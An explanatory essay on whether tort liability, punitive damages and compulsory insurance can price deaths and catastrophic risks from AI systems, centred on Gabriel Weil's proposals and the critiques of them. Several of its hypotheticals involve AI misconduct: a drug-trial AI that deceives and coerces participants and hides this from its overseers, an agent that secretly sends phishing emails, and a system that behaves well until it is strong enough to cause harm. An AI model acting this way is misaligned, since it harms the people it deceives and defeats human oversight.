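# Can liability damages put a full price on deaths and catastrophes caused by AI systems?

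## How damages are meant to put a price on harm

Tort liability is the duty to pay money to people one has wrongly harmed. The harmed person (the claimant) enforces it by suing whoever caused the harm (the defendant), and a court that finds for the claimant orders the defendant to pay damages. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists three purposes of tort law: to compensate people for injuries, to deter harmful conduct and to punish those who wrongfully injure others. Economists care mostly about deterrence. They reason that a company will take as much care as the harm warrants if it expects to pay for the harm it does.

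People are now applying that old argument to AI. In the United States, families have sued OpenAI over suicides that they say its chatbot encouraged, and some lawyers want the same kind of lawsuit to limit risks as large as a terrorist attack with a bioweapon that an AI system helped build. Whether damages can do this depends on what courts make defendants pay for, how often, and how much of the money plaintiffs actually receive.

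### Negligence and strict liability

Most American tort law is state law, and judges made most of it case by case. Its most general claim is negligence, which is harm through carelessness. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a scenario in which researchers at an AI company prompt a new model to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines. To win a negligence claim, an owner of one of those machines would have to prove that the company owed her a duty of reasonable care, that it breached the duty (through weak containment, say), that she suffered a kind of injury the law recognises, and that the breach caused it. To prove causation, she would have to show that the damage would not have happened without the breach and that the link between them was close enough, which usually means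 that the company could have foreseen harm of that sort.

Under strict liability, people who carry out an abnormally dangerous activity must pay for the harm it causes, even if they took reasonable precautions. Weil's examples in *Your AI Breaks It?* are harm from a neighbour's pet tiger and from rubble from someone else's dynamite. Sellers of defective products face a version of the same rule. AI developers already owe the ordinary duty of care, but whether strict liability applies to them is unsettled. Van der Merwe and colleagues noted in 2024 that courts rarely add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities. They also noted that few courts had considered whether software is a "product", and that most of those had not treated it as one unless it came inside a physical product.

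### What the money is for

Compensatory damages are meant to make up for the claimant's economic losses, such as medical bills and missed wages, and non-economic losses, such as pain or grief. Punitive damages are an additional amount meant to punish or deter, and American courts generally reserve them for malice or recklessness.

Death complicates this. At common law, a claim ended when the injured person died, so killing someone could cost a defendant less than maiming them. Legislatures responded in the nineteenth century with two kinds of statute, and most American states now have one, both or a blend. Suppose a faulty surgical robot injures a woman, who dies after six weeks in hospital. Her estate can bring a survival claim for losses she could have sued for herself, such as her hospital bills, six weeks of lost wages and, in most courts, her pain. Her husband and children can bring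 a wrongful death claim for their own losses, chiefly the income she would have spent on them and, in many states, her company.

Neither claim usually covers what her life was worth to her. Posner and Sunstein (2004) point out in *Dollars and Death* that American tort law generally disregards the dead person's own loss of welfare, while safety regulators count almost nothing else.

### The economic model

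When an AI system injures a bystander, the bystander bears the loss rather than the company that sold the system or the customer who bought it, so the system's price does not reflect that loss. Economists call such a loss an externality. Internalising it means making whoever creates the risk bear its full expected cost, so that they take it into account when deciding what to do. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University and the leading advocate of using tort law this way for AI, compares this to commuting in an interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. People choose reasonably well between walking and driving to work because most of the consequences, good and bad, fall on them. Liability is supposed to make a company weigh other people's losses as if they were its own.

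Arlen (1998) explains in *Tort Damages*, a survey of the economic literature, that a company takes the right amount of care when its expected liability equals the cost to society of the risk it creates. The company will then buy any precaution that costs less than the liability it avoids, and these are the precautions that are worth their cost to society.

Suppose an AI system runs the robots in a warehouse. Each year there is a 1-in-100 chance that a software fault starts a fire and burns down the shop next door, which is worth $1 million. The expected harm is $10,000 a year. A sensor that would prevent the fire costs $6,000 a year, so it is worth buying. If the warehouse company never has to pay for the damage, it has no financial reason to spend the $6,000. If it always has to pay in full, the sensor saves it an expected $10,000 a year, so it buys the sensor.

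Real defendants fall somewhere between never and always. How far a given harm enters a company's calculations depends on three quantities multiplied together:

**Share of harm priced = (chance of having to pay × award × share of the award collected) ÷ harm**

The chance of having to pay is the probability that the harm, once it has happened, leads to a judgment or settlement against the company. Suppose the shopkeeper can prove what started the fire only half the time, the average award is $900,000, and claimants collect 80% of what courts order. The share of the $1,000,000 harm that is priced is then 0.5 × 900,000 × 0.8 ÷ 1,000,000, or 36%. None of the three shortfalls looks extreme alone, but together they reduce the company's expected liability from $10,000 a year to $3,600, so it doesn't buy the sensor or any other precaution that costs between those two amounts.

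Jury errors don't distort a company's incentive to take precautions if awards that are too high and too low cancel out on average, because the company bases its decisions on what it expects to pay. Weil uses this argument to answer critics who doubt that juries can handle the calculations he wants from them.

### Dividing by the chance of paying

If the company escapes liability half the time but otherwise pays for the full harm, its expected liability is $5,000, still less than the price of the sensor. Doubling the award when a claim succeeds corrects this. An award of $2 million, paid in half the cases, averages $1 million per fire, which equals the harm. In general, the award should equal the harm divided by the probability of having to pay for it, so the multiplier is one over that probability.

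Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, based a theory of punitive damages on this arithmetic. They argued that, for deterrence, courts should ordinarily add punitive damages if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. Arlen cites an estimate that a substantial oil spill has a 60% chance of being traced to its source, so awards would have to be about 1.7 times the harm. She also cites studies from 1985 and 1993 in which fewer than 6% of the victims of medical negligence obtained any compensation, a rate at which awards would have to be more than sixteen times the harm.

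American courts instead consider how reprehensible the conduct was and how rich the defendant is, and Polinsky and Shavell criticised both practices. It is also awkward to give one claimant sixteen times her loss, so some economists would send the surplus to the state. The multiplier corrects for only one of the three quantities. If a defendant has no money left, a bigger award adds nothing to what the claimant collects.

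### When a partial price is enough

A company may still take enough care when the share priced is below 100%, because the formula fits negligence less well than it fits strict liability. Suppose the sensor instead costs $5,500 a year and stops six fires in ten. It is still worth having, because it cuts expected harm by $6,000, from $10,000 to $4,000. If the share priced is 80%, the sensor lowers the company's expected bill under strict liability from $8,000 to $3,200. That saves $4,800, which is less than the sensor costs, so the company does not buy it. Under negligence, a company that fits the sensor has taken reasonable care and owes nothing, even for the fires that still happen. Fitting it saves the whole $8,000, so the company buys it.

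Arlen credits the economist Robert Cooter with showing that this sudden drop to zero lets negligence work with awards below the full harm. She also reports the reply that a careless defendant is liable only for harm its carelessness caused, so a court that applied the rule exactly would charge the company only for the fires the sensor would have stopped. The saving would then go back to $4,800 and the advantage would disappear. How much negligence helps when awards are too low therefore depends on how precisely courts can work out what a missing precaution would have prevented, and this will often be hard with AI systems.

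A separate weakness of negligence is that the careful company pays nothing for the $4,000 of expected harm that remains, so it has no financial reason to consider running fewer robots. Strict liability would give it a reason by making it pay for that harm.

### Pricing a death

A burnt shop has a market price, but if the fire kills the shop's night guard, no sum paid afterwards could leave him as well off as before. Some writers have concluded that full compensation for death is infinite. Arlen gives David Friedman's answer, that the difficulty arises because money has no value to a dead person, rather than because of the value of life. Money does have value to living people, who routinely trade it against small risks of death.

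The value of a statistical life (VSL) is derived from trades between money and small risks of death. Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying this year, and each would pay $600 to eliminate it. Together they would pay $6 million to avoid one expected death, so the VSL for this group is $6 million. The figure adds up what many people would each pay to remove a small risk, before anyone knows who would have died, and nobody in the group has agreed to die for that amount.

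Economists often estimate the figure from the extra pay that workers require to take dangerous jobs. Arlen reports one such estimate by W. Kip Viscusi, which averaged $6.4 million and ranged from $1 million or less for workers in high-risk jobs to perhaps $10 million or more for those in very safe jobs. The US Environmental Protection Agency was using $6 million when Posner and Sunstein wrote, and American agencies have since used higher figures.

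Suppose the harm is measured by a VSL of $6 million, and the guard's family wins $2 million in half of such cases and collects all of it. Damages then average $1 million per death, or one sixth of the harm. Doubling the award to make up for the failed claims raises the share only to one third, because the original award covered only $2 million of the $6 million harm. To price the death in full, the court would have to double the $6 million and award $12 million.

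### Four kinds of case

The simplest case is a single death. For example, the estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, sued OpenAI over its chatbot, which the complaint says encouraged him. Ramakrishnan discusses the case in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) as one of the first tort suits over general-purpose AI models. The estate can sue, a court can hear the claim, and the defendant can pay. The doubts concern proof and the size of the award.

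An AI system can also shorten a life without ending it at once. If a diagnostic system misses a tumour, the patient may sue while still alive, with ten years left to live instead of thirty. The twenty lost years are most of the harm, but damages cover them only if the law lets someone claim for them.

Damages for mass death can exceed what the defendant is able to pay. At $6 million a life, a million deaths come to $6 trillion. A company that could raise $60 billion would pay only 1% of that, no matter how strong the claims or how generous the courts. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof when it cannot pay what a court would order, and the part it cannot pay does not deter it. Insurance can cover only some of the shortfall. Weil told AXRP that, to his understanding, the largest existing policies cover around $10 billion.

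Some irreversible harms would leave no one able to sue. Human extinction is the extreme case, but a catastrophe that stopped the courts from functioning would have the same legal result. The chance of having to pay would be zero, so damages would put no price on the risk, however large the award. The multiplier could not correct this, because it would require dividing by zero. Damages can cover this risk only if a court imposes them before the harm occurs, in a lawsuit over a smaller harm.

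### Three views

Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that damages can be made to price even catastrophes. When an AI system causes a smaller accident, one whose damages the defendant can pay, courts would add punitive damages in proportion to the catastrophe that the same system risked causing.

Van der Merwe and colleagues think liability is not enough on its own, but can fill the gap until regulation exists and support it afterwards. Ramakrishnan, writing alone two years later, adds that fear of lawsuits can discourage AI companies from investigating and disclosing their systems' dangers, and that regulation before harm occurs is therefore urgently needed.

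The third view is that damages are the wrong tool for pricing lives, because the person who lost most is dead and cannot use the money, while the living bear the cost of providing it. Several scholars in Arlen's survey argue that people would choose to insure only against financial losses. This suggests that any further charge needed for deterrence should not be paid to victims or their families.

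## The view that liability can be made to price catastrophic AI risk

Weil argues that AI developers keep most of the gains from a risky system while strangers bear most of the danger. On the AXRP podcast, he gave the example of a company with a 50% chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. The expected profit is $50 billion. Weil values a life at $10 million, a round number for the value American regulators use, so a one-in-a-million chance of eight billion deaths is an expected loss of $80 billion. The bet is profitable for the company even though the expected loss to the world is larger than the expected profit. The company's staff and shareholders would die too, but their lives are a tiny part of that loss.

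Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, points out that users who are harmed can switch to a competitor or demand compensation, which gives the seller some reason to make its product safer. But someone who catches a disease that a stranger engineered with an AI system's help was not a customer, so the seller has no business to lose from them.

The textbook remedy for an externality is a tax. Weil, who used to campaign for carbon taxes, thinks a tax suits climate change but not AI. Every tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage, so a government can tax emissions by the tonne, but nobody can trace a flooded house to one driver's exhaust. Weil sees no obvious unit to tax in AI, because two models of the same size may carry very different risks, depending on how carefully their developers trained and tested them. But when an AI system hurts somebody, he expects it will usually be possible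 to tell which system did it. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, therefore told California's advisers on AI policy that liability is the closest thing AI has to a carbon price.

Weil also thinks liability lets governments act while experts still disagree about the danger. A strict safety rule costs companies money from the start, so legislators must first agree that the danger justifies it. Under liability, a company that correctly believes its system is harmless pays no damages.

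### Why paying after a catastrophe is not enough

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil calls a risk uninsurable when the harm would be so large that no court could make anyone pay for it. A company that could raise at most $60 billion would lose everything if its system killed 10,000 people and damages were $6 million per death, so it has no financial reason to prefer a system that might kill 10,000 people to one that might kill a million. According to Weil, most of the expected harm from AI comes from uninsurable risks.

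Weil raised this objection in 2024 against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The company had told California lawmakers debating an AI safety bill that it favoured holding developers responsible for actual catastrophes over enforcing rules before any harm. Weil replied that such liability could not address the extinction risk that Anthropic's own chief executive had publicly warned about.

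His remedy, proposed in 2024, combines strict liability, compulsory insurance and a new use of punitive damages. Harvard Law School's notice for his February talk there, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), lists the same three parts.

### Strict liability

Weil notes that when an SUV driver hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver could have used a smaller car or whether the trip was worth the risk to pedestrians. He expects courts to treat AI developers the same way. They would check whether a company had applied the usual training and testing methods, but not whether it should have deployed such a system at all.

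Weil thinks that question matters most because nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI systems reliably safe. The best precaution may often be to wait. He told AXRP that a company facing a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction should wait six months if better tools for examining the inside of a model would arrive in that time. A plaintiff would struggle to win a negligence case by arguing that the company should have waited. Under strict liability, the company has to weigh the profit it would lose by waiting against the liability it would avoid. It also gains from discovering new precautions, whereas under negligence it gains only from adopting known ones.

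Judges could apply strict liability by classifying the training and deployment of frontier systems as abnormally dangerous. Weil thinks existing law allows this but doubts that judges will do it unprompted, and he has helped write bills in Rhode Island and New York. He illustrates the Rhode Island bill with a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable online business, and the agent secretly sends phishing emails and steals people's identities. Neither the user nor any firm that adapted the model intended this or could reasonably have foreseen it. If a human who did the same would be liable, the bill makes the developer liable, no matter how careful the developer was.

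Neither bill covers cases in which a person deliberately misuses a system. In *Liability for AI Harms*, a July 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Weil explained that liability for misuse is easier to attack politically because opponents can compare it to suing a steak knife's maker over a stabbing. He did not expect either bill to advance that year.

A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, would apply liability more broadly. A developer that published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, would be strictly liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophic harm from any use of them. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (Tsalidis, 2026) supports strict liability on the ground that a single failure could do more damage than any victim, deployer or insurer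 could absorb. By Weil's reasoning, strict liability alone would be inadequate in such a case, because the developer could not absorb the damage either.

Van der Merwe and colleagues worried that strict liability would hold back innovation. Weil answers that it would stop only projects whose risks exceed their benefits. Weil also argues that if AI brings benefits its developers can't charge for, governments should subsidise them directly instead of excusing developers from liability for harm. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, objects that broad strict liability would duplicate insurance cover and raise its total cost. If that extra cost exceeds the gain in safety, the rule hurts the people it is meant to protect. This objection seems strongest for ordinary injuries, which health and life insurance often cover already. It has less force for a catastrophe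 large enough to overwhelm those policies too.

### Compulsory insurance

A company that thinks its system is harmless expects to pay no damages, so the threat of damages doesn't change its behavior. When AXRP host Daniel Filan raised this problem, Weil gave Meta as his example, because Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, did not believe in existential risk from AI.

Weil therefore wants legislatures to require developers to carry liability insurance, with more coverage for systems with more dangerous capabilities. A regulator would estimate the worst harm a system could plausibly do and require enough coverage to match. The developer could deploy the system only if it found an insurer willing to sell it a policy it could afford, or investors willing to put up the money instead. The insurer loses money if it underestimates the risk, so it has reason to be cautious even when the developer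 is not. It can also offer a lower premium to a developer that adds a safeguard. The developer has to pay the premium from the day of deployment, before any lawsuit.

Weil and Arnold stress that this works only alongside liability. If the law did not make developers pay for some kind of harm, insurers would not have to pay for it either, and premiums would not reflect that risk.

Insurers may also be unable to price such policies. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) observes that the probability of a rare risk from a new technology will stay very uncertain for some time. In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, Reti and Weil (2026) accept that insurers cannot currently cover extreme AI catastrophes and propose catastrophe bonds instead. Investors would earn high interest on the bonds but lose some or all of their money if a defined disaster occurred. Regulators could make such cover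 a condition of a licence. Reti and Weil think the industry could begin with $350 million to $500 million of cover in total. The larger sum would cover damages of $10 million each for 50 deaths.

### Punitive damages for a near miss

Weil's main example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from the humans in charge. A hundred participants fall ill and sue, each having suffered $100,000 of harm. Their compensation comes to $10 million, which the company can pay.

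Weil argues that the company should pay much more, because when it deployed the system it could not have known that the failure would be so mild. A system with more ambitious goals might have behaved well until it had the chance to do something far worse. If the jury decides that deployment carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm is $2 billion. Weil would add $20 million in punitive damages to each participant's $100,000, so that the company pays the $2 billion now, while a court can still collect it. He calls this pulling the expected liability forward.

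Courts would have to drop their usual requirement of malice or recklessness to use punitive damages this way, and constitutional limits make them wary of punitive awards 200 times the compensation. Weil told the AXRP podcast that he did not expect judges to make the change unprompted, and that legislatures almost never make it easier to sue. He hopes that politicians will one day consider banning or pausing AI development, and that a duty to pay for risk will look moderate by comparison.

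### The formula

In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives a formula for one plaintiff's punitive damages:

**S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)**

- **S** is the punitive award to this plaintiff.
- **N** is the expected uninsurable harm, meaning the probability of each catastrophe too large to pay for, multiplied by its size and added up. The jury estimates it as a reasonable person would have done when the company decided to train or deploy the system.
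- **CP** is this plaintiff's compensatory damages.
- **CT** is the total payable harm to be expected from the company's conduct.
- **EP** is the elasticity of the uninsurable risk with respect to this plaintiff's kind of injury. It measures how far precautions against the injury also reduce the catastrophic risk. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, EP is 1. If they reduce the catastrophic risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2.
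- **EA** is the average of these elasticities across all the payable harms.

Suppose a system has a 1-in-100,000 chance of killing one million people. At $14.2 million a life, in line with what American regulators now use, the deaths would cost $14.2 trillion, so N is $142 million. Suppose also that the only payable accident the system can cause is one like that in the drug trial, which has a 10% chance of happening and would do $50 million of harm. CT is then $5 million, and the victims' combined damages are ten times that. Because there is only one kind of payable accident, EP and EA are equal and cancel out. The total punitive award is $142 million × 10, or $1.42 billion. The company has a 10% chance of paying it, so its expected payment is $142 million, which equals the expected harm from the one million deaths.

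The result depends on setting CT to the expected payable harm, not the harm that actually happened. Weil isn't consistent about this. He defines CT as an expected figure but suggests that jurors could estimate it from the harm the system has done, and in the drug trial example he awards N itself without dividing by the accident's probability. If the jury in the worked example also skipped that division, it would award $142 million. With a 10% chance of paying that, the company would expect to pay $14.2 million, a tenth of the right amount.

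### How far a wrong guess moves the award

Each figure in the example is a guess. The table shows the award if the jury makes one figure ten times lower or higher and leaves the rest unchanged.

| Figure | Starting value | Award if ten times lower | Award if ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the catastrophe | 1 in 100,000 | $142 million | $14.2 billion |
| Deaths in the catastrophe | 1 million | $142 million | $14.2 billion |
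| Value of each life | $14.2 million | $142 million | $14.2 billion |
| Chance of the payable accident | 10% | $14.2 billion | $142 million |

Two such errors can cancel out or compound. If the jury overestimates the probability of the catastrophe by a factor of ten and underestimates the probability of the accident by the same factor, the award is $142 billion. If it makes both errors in the opposite direction, the award is $14.2 million.

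The elasticities affect how punitive damages are divided among accidents, but not the total the company expects to pay. Suppose the system also makes billing errors that are certain to cost customers $5 million. CT is now $10 million, half from each kind of harm. If deception in drug trials has an elasticity of 1 and billing errors have an elasticity of 0.2, the average is 0.6, and the punitive damages are about $1.18 billion for a deception accident and about $24 million for the billing errors. If precautions against deception actually have a tenth of the assumed effect on the catastrophe, the correct awards are $473 million and $95 million. In both cases the company expects to pay $142 million in punitive damages.

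### Can developers suppress the warning accidents?

A warning accident, which Weil calls a warning shot or near miss, is useful only if preventing it also makes the catastrophe less likely. A developer might train its system not to deceive patients in drug trials without fixing whatever would make it dangerous if it had more power. Weil told AXRP that he worries about this and called it a Goodharting problem, after the rule that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it.

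The formula partly prevents a developer from lowering its expected punitive damages without reducing the risk of catastrophe. Suppose the developer halves the chance of the drug trial accident, from 10% to 5%, and does nothing about the catastrophe. CT halves, so the award doubles to $2.84 billion, and the company still expects to pay $142 million in punitive damages. It can reduce that sum only by reducing N. The elasticity weights also assign more of the punitive damages to accidents whose prevention would make the catastrophe less likely.

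But the defence fails if jurors don't notice that the accident has become rarer. If they still assume a 10% chance, the award stays at $1.42 billion, and the developer has halved its expected payment without making the catastrophe any less likely. The defence also fails once the award is too large for the developer to pay. Suppose the developer can pay no more than $10 billion, the size of the largest existing insurance policies. Once the accident's chance falls below about 1.4%, the correct award exceeds $10 billion, and suppressing the accident further saves the developer money. At a chance of 1 in 1,000, the award should be $142 billion, but the developer would pay at most $10 billion. Its expected payment would be $10 million, about 7% of the expected harm.

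The elasticity weight also has a gap, because it compares accidents only with each other. If billing errors were the only payable harm, EP and EA would both be 0.2 and the weight would be 1. Billing errors would then carry the entire $142 million, even though preventing them does little to prevent the catastrophe. A court could close the gap by refusing punitive damages whenever EP is low, but then nothing would price the catastrophe.

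Weil adds that his scheme could work without any company paying damages, as long as companies expect to pay if an accident happens. That is true, but a lack of lawsuits would not show whether developers had made their systems safe or had only prevented the accidents that lead to court.

### Catastrophes that give no warning

Some systems might cause no small accidents. Weil himself points out that a system aware of its situation could behave well until it was strong enough to succeed in causing harm.

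His rule is that if a catastrophe would do *n* times as much harm as a company can be made to pay for, warning accidents must be at least *n* times as likely as the catastrophe. He gave The Cognitive Revolution the example of a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe when the most anyone can insure is $1 trillion. The catastrophe is ten times the limit, so the chance of a warning accident must be at least 1%. He called the $1 trillion limit a round number that was probably too high. With a $10 billion limit, the catastrophe would be 1,000 times the limit, and a warning accident would have to be certain.

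Weil (2024) accepts in *The limits of liability* that punitive damages fail when warnings are too rare. He describes his response most fully in the 2025 interview. A regulator would set the amount of insurance each system needs. If it concluded that liability and insurance could not cover the risk, it could ask a court to forbid the company to train or deploy the system, or to impose conditions. This would apply to a system with a 5% chance of causing human extinction, because even the expected harm would be more than anyone could pay. Weil thinks such powers would be politically very difficult to obtain, and he would not be optimistic if the world turned out to need them.

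He did offer one reason for hope, which is that a company will buy a cheap precaution that removes most of the danger even when it expects to pay for only part of the harm. In the worked example, a company that expected to pay only $10 million of the $142 million would still gain from buying a $5 million safeguard that eliminated the catastrophic risk, but not from a six-month delay that cost it $50 million.

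In 2024 Weil wrote that he saw no strong reason to expect warnings to be rare, or to expect that preventing small accidents would leave the large risk in place. Whether his scheme can reach the largest risks depends on both assumptions, and he didn't claim to have measured either.

### Can a jury estimate the probability of a catastrophe?

Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, asked Weil what the drug trial, in which an AI system lied to patients, was a near miss for. A court would have to estimate the probability of something much worse from that incident. Weil answered that it depends on what the system could do. If it had little ability beyond running trials, the danger was small. If it could have designed a biological weapon or taken over other computers, the jury would have to ask how likely it was, at deployment, that the system would have goals that led it to do so.

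He would have specialists supply the numbers. They would run one set of tests to estimate the probability that the system can cause a given catastrophe, and another to estimate the probability that it would if it could. If those came to 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, the probability of the catastrophe would be 1 in 100,000. Adding up all the catastrophes tested would give a minimum for N, since the testers might have missed some. The accident could help them decide what to test, but they should not raise their estimate just because it happened, since the company did not know that it would.

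Each side would bring its own experts, and Weil accepts that juries would make mistakes. He relies on their errors averaging out, but errors as large as those in the table don't. Suppose a third of juries award the correct $1.42 billion, a third award ten times too much and a third ten times too little. The average award is about $5.3 billion, nearly four times the correct figure, because the high awards raise the average far more than the low ones reduce it.

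The economist Robin Hanson had earlier proposed a fixed formula, partly to limit such discretion. Juries would go through a list of ways an AI system can be dangerous, and punitive damages would rise with the number that applied. Weil told AXRP that he found the formula arbitrary and that many items on the list had no clear yes-or-no answer. He would welcome a simpler rule that approximated his own formula, but did not think anyone yet knew how to write one.

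His broader answer is that every policy on AI risk needs an estimate of the risk. A regulator deciding how strict to make a safety rule has to estimate it before anything has gone wrong, while a jury can study an actual failure. The jury does have better information, but its task is harder. A regulator deciding whether to require a $1 million test needs to know only whether the test prevents more than $1 million of expected harm, whereas a jury has to settle on one number, and a tenfold error can change the award by billions.

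The claim that liability works without agreement about the danger holds for compensatory damages, which depend on harm that has already happened. It is weaker for the punitive damages Weil proposes. When Labenz questioned him, Weil conceded that these partly resemble regulation in advance, since they charge a company for a catastrophe that never occurred.

### Lawyers instead of safety

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that companies would respond to such awards by making their systems safer. He calls this use of punitive damages unprecedented and argues that courts' estimates would be improvised and vary widely. A company facing such unpredictable awards might consider good lawyers a more reliable investment than safety work.

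The worked example shows how this could happen. The company expects to pay $142 million. Suppose that for $20 million its lawyers can halve the chance that a court makes it pay, and that for $50 million its engineers can halve the catastrophic risk. Either would cut the expected payment by $71 million, so if the lawyers weren't an option, the company would pay the engineers. But the lawyers are cheaper, and once it has hired them, its expected payment is only $71 million. Halving the risk would then cut that payment by $35.5 million, which is less than the engineers cost, so the company leaves the risk as it is.

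Weil's scheme offers some protection against this, because strict liability removes the argument over whether the company was careful, which would otherwise take up much of the lawyers' work. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a survey of AI insurance, similarly argues that strict liability would lead insurers to concentrate on the technology instead of on gaming legal risk. But the parties could still dispute the size of N, and an insurer that has to pay the award has as much reason as the developer to hire lawyers to fight it. The survey also notes that some other scholars would limit or bar punitive damages, which Weil would expand.

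Trout would replace the lawsuits with a fee that developers pay to the government for each large training run. The government would base the fee on regular surveys of experts, including the developers themselves, and would pay respondents in a way that rewards honest and informative answers. Developers would know the fee in advance and could see which risks to reduce to lower it. Weil and Arnold consider a tax on AI risk impracticable because nobody can measure the risk beforehand. But the jury in Weil's scheme would have to estimate much the same quantity, the risk as it stood on the day of deployment, although jurors would have an actual failure to learn from.

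## The view that liability can do only part of the work

Trout and several other writers would keep liability but deal with catastrophic risk before anything goes wrong, without relying on a jury to work out the sums. Some want safety rules, while others want a state fee, compulsory insurance or a tax. They have to explain why lawsuits are not enough and how anyone else could judge the risk better than a court.

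### What lawsuits do well and badly

When van der Merwe and colleagues wrote in May 2024, the United States had little or no regulation of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. They said that anyone forced to choose between regulation and tort law should probably choose regulation. But nobody knew when Congress would act, and tort law already applied to AI developers. They therefore proposed using tort law as a stopgap and keeping it as a supplement once regulators handled most of the oversight.

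People who held this view still saw strengths in liability. A regulator has to write its rules before it knows what will go wrong, and may fall behind the technology. A court judges an accident afterward, so it can ask what care was reasonable for that system at that time. Companies may also find it easier to lobby one federal agency than the courts of fifty states. Lawsuits also give companies more reason to follow safety rules. Suppose a rule requires developers to test whether a model can help make a bioweapon. A developer that skips the test risks a fine and, if someone is hurt, a lawsuit in which the skipped test is strong evidence of negligence. Even a developer that runs the test may lose in court if a careful company would have done more.

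Their list of weaknesses is longer. If a thief uses an AI system to steal a woman's bank password, she may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which system. Some harms, such as interference in an election, don't injure anyone in a way that courts compensate. Judges sometimes refuse to impose enormous liability because they think it unfair. Lawsuits can take years or decades. Most end in a settlement, so there are few rulings from which other developers can learn what courts expect.

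Liability also relies on each developer's estimate of the danger. Suppose five companies could each release the same kind of system, and their estimates of its risk vary around the true figure. The company with the lowest estimate is the most likely to release it, and that estimate is probably too low. Van der Merwe and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who overvalued the prize the most. A rule that binds all five companies applies regardless of their estimates.

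Weil answered that legislatures could speed things up by writing his liability rules into statute, and that compulsory insurance would bring in someone more cautious than the developer. He added that regulators can make companies adopt known precautions but are bad at making them look for new ones. He also conceded that liability cannot cover some harms. For example, if Meta published a model, Chinese developers learned from it, and OpenAI hurried to stay ahead of them and released something dangerous, no court would hold Meta responsible. Weil thinks this may justify regulating the open release of models directly. Both sides would combine liability with regulation, and they disagree mainly about which to rely on more.

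### When liability discourages care

Ramakrishnan goes further and argues that the threat of lawsuits can add to the danger. A developer that suspects its model has been harming users gains little if it investigates and finds nothing, and if it does find harm, its report may help the victims sue. The developer may therefore be better off not investigating. Companies in any industry face this temptation, but Ramakrishnan finds it especially troubling in AI because so many of the people who could discover the dangers work for the developers.

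A large claim can also make a company more reckless, leading to what Ramakrishnan calls a gamble for resurrection. Suppose a developer worth $20 billion expects to lose a $30 billion lawsuit in two years. It will go bankrupt unless it makes a lot of money first. A rushed launch that might earn $40 billion or kill thousands of people looks attractive, because the company will be ruined anyway if it does nothing.

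He also disputes Weil's preference for strict liability. In his example, a developer with less than $1 trillion can release a model in a way that carries a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, or in a more profitable way that carries a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it chooses the larger profit. Under negligence, a jury might decide that a developer that chose the safer release owes nothing, which gives the developer a reason to be careful. Weil intends his punitive damages to provide that reason under strict liability, but they can do so only if the developer expects a smaller accident to come first.

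Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on a developer that failed to investigate a harm or hire independent auditors, and could make its directors personally liable after a catastrophe. He doubts these measures would be enough. He wants the law to require developers to investigate the dangers of their systems, and to give independent parties the power to check that they do.

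### A fee for each training run

Trout points out that governments already bear much of the risk of a catastrophe, because they cannot credibly refuse to help the victims or rescue an important industry afterward. In effect, they provide free insurance, and Trout proposes that they charge for it.

Every developer that trained a model with more than a set amount of effective compute (computing power adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms) would have to join the scheme and pay a fee for each training run. In return, the government would cover the developer's liability for the disasters the scheme includes. A government agency would set a cost for each kind of disaster, and experts would estimate the probabilities in a regular survey. If the scheme included only the disaster used earlier to test Weil's formula, which has a 1-in-100,000 chance of happening and would kill one million people,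 valued at $14.2 million each, the fee would be $142 million.

Weil's formula gives the developer the same expected bill, but as a 10% chance of paying $1.42 billion. Under Trout's scheme, the developer pays even if no warning accident ever happens, and nobody has to estimate how likely such an accident was. The developer needs enough money to cover the expected harm rather than an award ten times as large. Trout also thinks developers could see more clearly from the fee what to fix. A company that had to pay $1.42 billion because its system deceived patients would have to work out which larger danger the jury had in mind, whereas the survey questions would specify the disasters in advance.

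The experts would include the developers, who have a reason to understate the risk. Trout would therefore pay respondents using the Bayesian Truth Serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer. The payment is higher for answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. Suppose respondents predict on average that 25% will say the chance of a disaster is above 1 in 100,000, and 40% do. The score for that answer is the natural logarithm of 40 ÷ 25, or about 0.47. The score for the opposite answer, which 60% gave and 75% were expected to give, is about −0.22. People who hold an opinion usually expect it to be more common than other people do, so a respondent should expect others to underestimate how common her sincere answer is, and should therefore expect to earn the most by giving it.

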